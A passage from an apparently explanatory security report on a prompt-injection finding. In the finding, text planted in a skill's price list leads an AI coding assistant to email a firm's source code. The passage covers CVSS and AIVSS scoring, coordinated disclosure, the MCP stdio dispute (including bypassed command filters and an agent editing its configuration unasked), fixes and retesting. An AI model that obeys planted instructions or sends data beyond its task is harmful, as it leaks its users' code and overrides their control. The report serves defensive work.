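| Attack requirements | None | The assistant needs no unusual set-up |
| Privileges required | None | The attacker has no account at Marlow |
| User interaction | Passive | A developer asks an ordinary question |
| Confidentiality of the vulnerable system | High | Source code gets out |
| The other five impact metrics | None | The testers saw no other damage |

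In the code of Debian's CVSS package, a flaw gets the top level for ease of access only if an attacker can use it over a network, without privileges and without any action by a user. Marlow's finding requires a developer to ask a question, so it gets the middle level. The table gives 7.2 for the full combination, and a deduction for the kinds of damage the finding doesn't cause lowers the base score to 7.1, which counts as "high".

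There is no separate metric for the success rate. A scorer could change "attack requirements" to "present", as people do for attacks that depend on winning a race against another program, but an attack that works 3% of the time would get the same value as one that works 50% of the time.

### Scoring it with OWASP's system

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from the CVSS base score and adjusts it for the agent. Huang (2026) announced the current version on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. Spektion, a security company, lists AIVSS's parts as the CVSS base score, an agentic risk score, a threat multiplier and a mitigation factor.

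The principle is easiest to see in the earlier version 0.5, which had a one-line formula:

AIVSS = (CVSS base score + agentic risk score) ÷ 2 × threat multiplier

The agentic risk score adds up ten traits of the agent, such as its autonomy and its use of tools, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. If Marlow's team gives the assistant 1 for five traits, including tool use and memory, 0.5 for three, and 0 for two, including contact with other agents, the total is 6.5. With the flaw's own score of 7.1 and the threat multiplier at 1, its worst case, the result is (7.1 + 6.5) ÷ 2 = 6.8. The same flaw in an agent with a risk score of 9.5 would be rated 8.3.

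CVSS gives both agents 7.1 because its base score describes the flaw, not how independently the agent acts. AIVSS gives them different scores because it averages the CVSS score with a score for the agent. But this averaging lets a fairly low-risk agent reduce the score of a serious leak, which is hard to justify when the code has already been leaked.

This finding would not score 6.8 under version 0.8. *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* describes its agent traits as amplifying the CVSS score, and the new mitigation factor would lower the score to reflect Marlow's mail controls. A report should therefore state the version next to any AIVSS score.

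### What critics say about the scores

Rapid7 (2023) objects that CVSS scores depend on the assessor's interpretation. In Marlow's finding, for example, if the leaked file came from the code host instead of the developer's machine, an assessor could count the host as a second affected system, which would raise the score from 7.1 to 8.3. Rapid7 also points out that most organisations never fill in the threat and environmental metrics, because they would rather spend the time elsewhere.

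FIRST replies in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* that a base score describes the worst case on any system, and that users should add the other metrics before setting priorities. Those metrics can change a score a lot. If nobody outside the team knows of the price list attack, the "unreported" threat value lowers Marlow's score to about 4.9, or "medium". FIRST's reply answers the complaint about using base scores alone, but not the one about effort.

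*AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, the guide to an outside tool, warns that CVSS scores are ranks. The step from 2 to 5 may not equal the step from 4 to 7, so averaging scores can mislead. This is a good argument against the version 0.5 formula. The tool instead sorts findings into bands, which would be enough for Marlow because Marlow only has to decide what to fix first.

The bug bounty company Intigriti considers CVSS the right tool for many AI security findings but not for AI safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a separate scale for jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the scale rates what a jailbreak lets someone do, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. CVSS suits the price list finding better than this scale does, because a leak of source code is a conventional security harm.

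AIVSS is still a draft that few organisations have adopted, whereas the US vulnerability database already supports CVSS 4.0, according to NIST's *NVD CVSS v4.0 Official Support*. Marlow should report the success rate, the CVSS score and the answers behind that score, so that a supplier who disagrees can see which answer to dispute.

### Telling everyone who has to act

| Party | What Marlow would report | What it could change |
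|---|---|---|
| Maker of the assistant | Text from a skill's website can make the assistant send mail | Ask the user before sending files |
| Author of the mail tool server | The server accepts any recipient | Add a list of permitted recipients |
| Author of the price skill | The skill loads its price list as free text | Supply only names and numbers |
| Skill registry | Nothing, unless the published skill is malicious | Remove the skill and warn its users |
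| Developer of the model | The wording that worked, and how often | Train the model to resist it |

Marlow's team planted the text in its own copy of the skill, so it should make clear in its report that the real author did nothing malicious. If the team finds a harmful skill on the registry, it should tell the registry first, because the author may be the attacker, as with the imitation Postmark server.

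If one party publishes a shared flaw before the others have a fix, it puts the others' users at risk. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* is meant to prevent this among the protocol's official developer kits. The maintainers who receive a report check whether the other kits have the same flaw, then coordinate to release the fixes together.

Suppliers don't always agree that they have anything to fix. OX Security's *MCP Security Alert* describes three vulnerability reports the company made in late 2025. One maintainer replied after 80 days that the flaw had been patched. Another project dismissed the report it received because its software was only a local application for now. Microsoft replied that its tool was working as designed.

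### The dispute over MCP's local transport

OX Security had a much larger disagreement of this kind in 2026. An agent's software can start an MCP tool server as an ordinary program on the same machine, a method known as stdio. The command that starts the server comes from a configuration file or form. The official developer kits run whatever command they receive and return an error only afterwards if it didn't start a tool server.

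OX contacted Anthropic, which created MCP, on 7 January and published *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* in April. Its researchers had found products where an outsider could supply the command, some of which had web forms that anyone could reach. In Windsurf, a code editor, planted text could make the agent change the configuration without asking the user. OX made more than 30 reports to individual projects and counts more than ten CVEs. Its table lists ten products, but two share one CVE number. The Hacker News (2026) adds another product, Flowise, and notes that other researchers had reported flaws with the same cause over the previous year.

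SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports that developers patched more than ten serious vulnerabilities, but OX's own table marks only three as patched. OX's figure of 150 million downloads probably counts many installations twice. It roughly equals the sum of the figures that flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* gives for the official Python kit (73 million), LiteLLM (57 million) and FastMCP (22 million), and the last two build on MCP.

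Anthropic declined to change the design. According to flyingpenguin, it replied that "this design does represent a secure default". Anthropic considers developers responsible for checking what goes into the command, and it later advised people to use stdio adapters with caution.

Anthropic and OX disagree about whether a library should trust its configuration. Anthropic holds that whoever configures a tool server is choosing a program to run, so the library is meant to run it. The protocol's security policy reflects the same position, that a malicious local server can already run any code because someone chose to run it. OX replies that in practice the configuration comes from web forms, marketplaces and agents, and The Hacker News quotes the company as saying, "Shifting responsibility to implementers does not transfer the risk."

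Hirschberg (2026), in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*, defends Anthropic's position. He accepts OX's findings but points out that Git, Jupyter, npm and many other developer tools also run commands from files. He sees a flaw only where untrusted input reaches the command. Smimite, in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, adds that every product OX listed is on the side that starts servers, so the flaw is not really at the core of MCP.

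OX's best evidence comes from the developers who tried to filter commands, as Anthropic asks. CSO Online's *RCE by design* (2026) reports that few products filtered commands, and that OX easily got past the filters in Flowise and Upsonic. Both filters allowed a program that can itself run other commands. If careful developers get this wrong, leaving the filtering to each developer will keep producing the same flaw.

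The same evidence counts against OX's proposal that the official kits check commands against a list, though, because that list could have the same gap as the lists in Flowise and Upsonic. OX's other main proposal, to start only servers described in a fixed manifest, is stronger because outsiders would no longer supply free-form commands. Cantina, another security company, similarly suggests letting users pick an approved server by name and having the software look up the command.

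Anthropic has the better argument about who is to blame for the individual flaws, because a web form that lets strangers start programs is a mistake in that product. But one safer default would protect projects whose developers never think about the problem, so OX has the better argument about prevention. Hirschberg comes close to granting this when he writes that developer tools were designed for a person to review such files, and that agents can now write them.

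Several participants in this debate have something to sell. OX and ARMO, Hirschberg's company, sell security products, and flyingpenguin's author built a rival gateway for agents.

Anthropic was also no longer the only party that could change the design. It had given MCP to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and the protocol's transports group now handles the isolation of local servers. The protocol already required software with one-click installation to show users the exact command and get their approval. Delimarsky (2025), who sets out this rule in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, acknowledges that users may approve a harmful command.

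Marketplaces are another place to stop these attacks. bdtechtalks reports in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that OX submitted a harmless test entry to 11 directories and that nine published it without a security review. GitHub rejected it.

The July 2026 revision of MCP gives developers more to check. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) summarises a report by the internet company Akamai. Akamai found that the revision removes some old weaknesses and strengthens authentication, but may let attackers tamper with working data now held on the agent's side. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, also concludes that enforcement has moved from the protocol to the companies using it. For Marlow, that means finding out who can edit the tool server configuration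 on each developer's machine, and making sure the assistant can't.

### Comparing the fixes

| Fix | Effect on the price list attack | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the skill | Ends this route at once | Other skills and web pages can carry the same text |
| Pin the skill | None, because the price list is on a website | Pinning helps only with files that Marlow stores |
| Narrow the mail permission | The code can't leave by email, whatever the model does | The assistant can still run commands that send data |
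| Require approval for each email | A developer can stop the leak | Developers may approve without reading |
| Retrain the model | The attack should work less often | Other wordings may still work |

Marlow should narrow the mail permission first, because it can do that the same day without waiting for a supplier, and the block doesn't depend on recognising the attack. It should also restrict which outside addresses the assistant's commands can reach. If the developers need the price skill, an engineer could copy the prices to Marlow's own server each week, keeping only names and numbers.

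Approval works best when it is rare and specific. Hirschberg recommends the approach of direnv, a tool that requires approval once for each settings file and again only if the contents change. Marlow could use this for tool descriptions and skills, but it would be less useful for email because every message is different. Cantina cites a similar fix that stopped the agent in Cursor, a code editor, from changing sensitive MCP files without approval.

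Only the small firm that supplied the model, or another firm able to retrain it, can carry out the last fix. It could take weeks and might reduce the 3% without reaching zero. It would still be worth requesting, because it could help where Marlow has no permission that could be removed.

### Retesting

The team should first repeat the original attack under the original conditions. If the attack still succeeded 3% of the time, there would be a 54% chance of seeing no successes in 20 runs, and about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100. Showing that retraining had cut the rate from 3% to 1% would take roughly 770 runs before the change and as many after it. A blocked mail address takes far fewer runs to check, because one attempt by each route will show whether the block works.

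Repeating the original attack after a fix shows only that this attack no longer works. A developer may have blocked the exact wording in the report, or a model may have learned to recognise it. Security Unlocked reports that researchers got past an earlier patch in PraisonAI, a framework for building agents. The filters in Flowise and Upsonic would also have passed a test that used only the commands their developers expected.

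Someone who knows how the fix works should therefore write new attacks against it. For Marlow, that means new wordings in the price list, the same request hidden in a different skill, and attempts to send the file other than by email. The team should also run ordinary tasks, because a fix that stops developers from sending legitimate mail won't last. It should add both sets of attacks to the fixed test it reruns after each change to the assistant.

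### What law and certification require

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents affecting a product, but the final report is due a month after the fuller notification.

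Evidence in the logs that a real attacker had used the flaw would start this clock. A red team's finding alone doesn't, because an authorised test is not an attack. Marlow only uses its assistant internally, so the duty falls on the companies that sell Marlow the software. If Marlow began selling the assistant to other freight companies in the EU, it would become a manufacturer too.

Constantin observes that the new deadline is not aimed at excessive agency. A company might reasonably doubt that an agent has a "vulnerability" if it misuses a permission it was meant to have. Most of the act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027. One will require manufacturers who find a flaw in a component, including an open-source one, to report it to the component's maintainer.

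The AIUC-1 standard is voluntary, so no seller has to meet it unless a customer insists. Alongside AIVSS 0.8, OWASP published a guide that maps the scoring system to AIUC-1, which may help a seller use scored findings as evidence for a certificate. Marlow should still ask a certified seller for the findings, the date of the last retest and the versions tested, because the seller may have changed a tool server or a skill since then.
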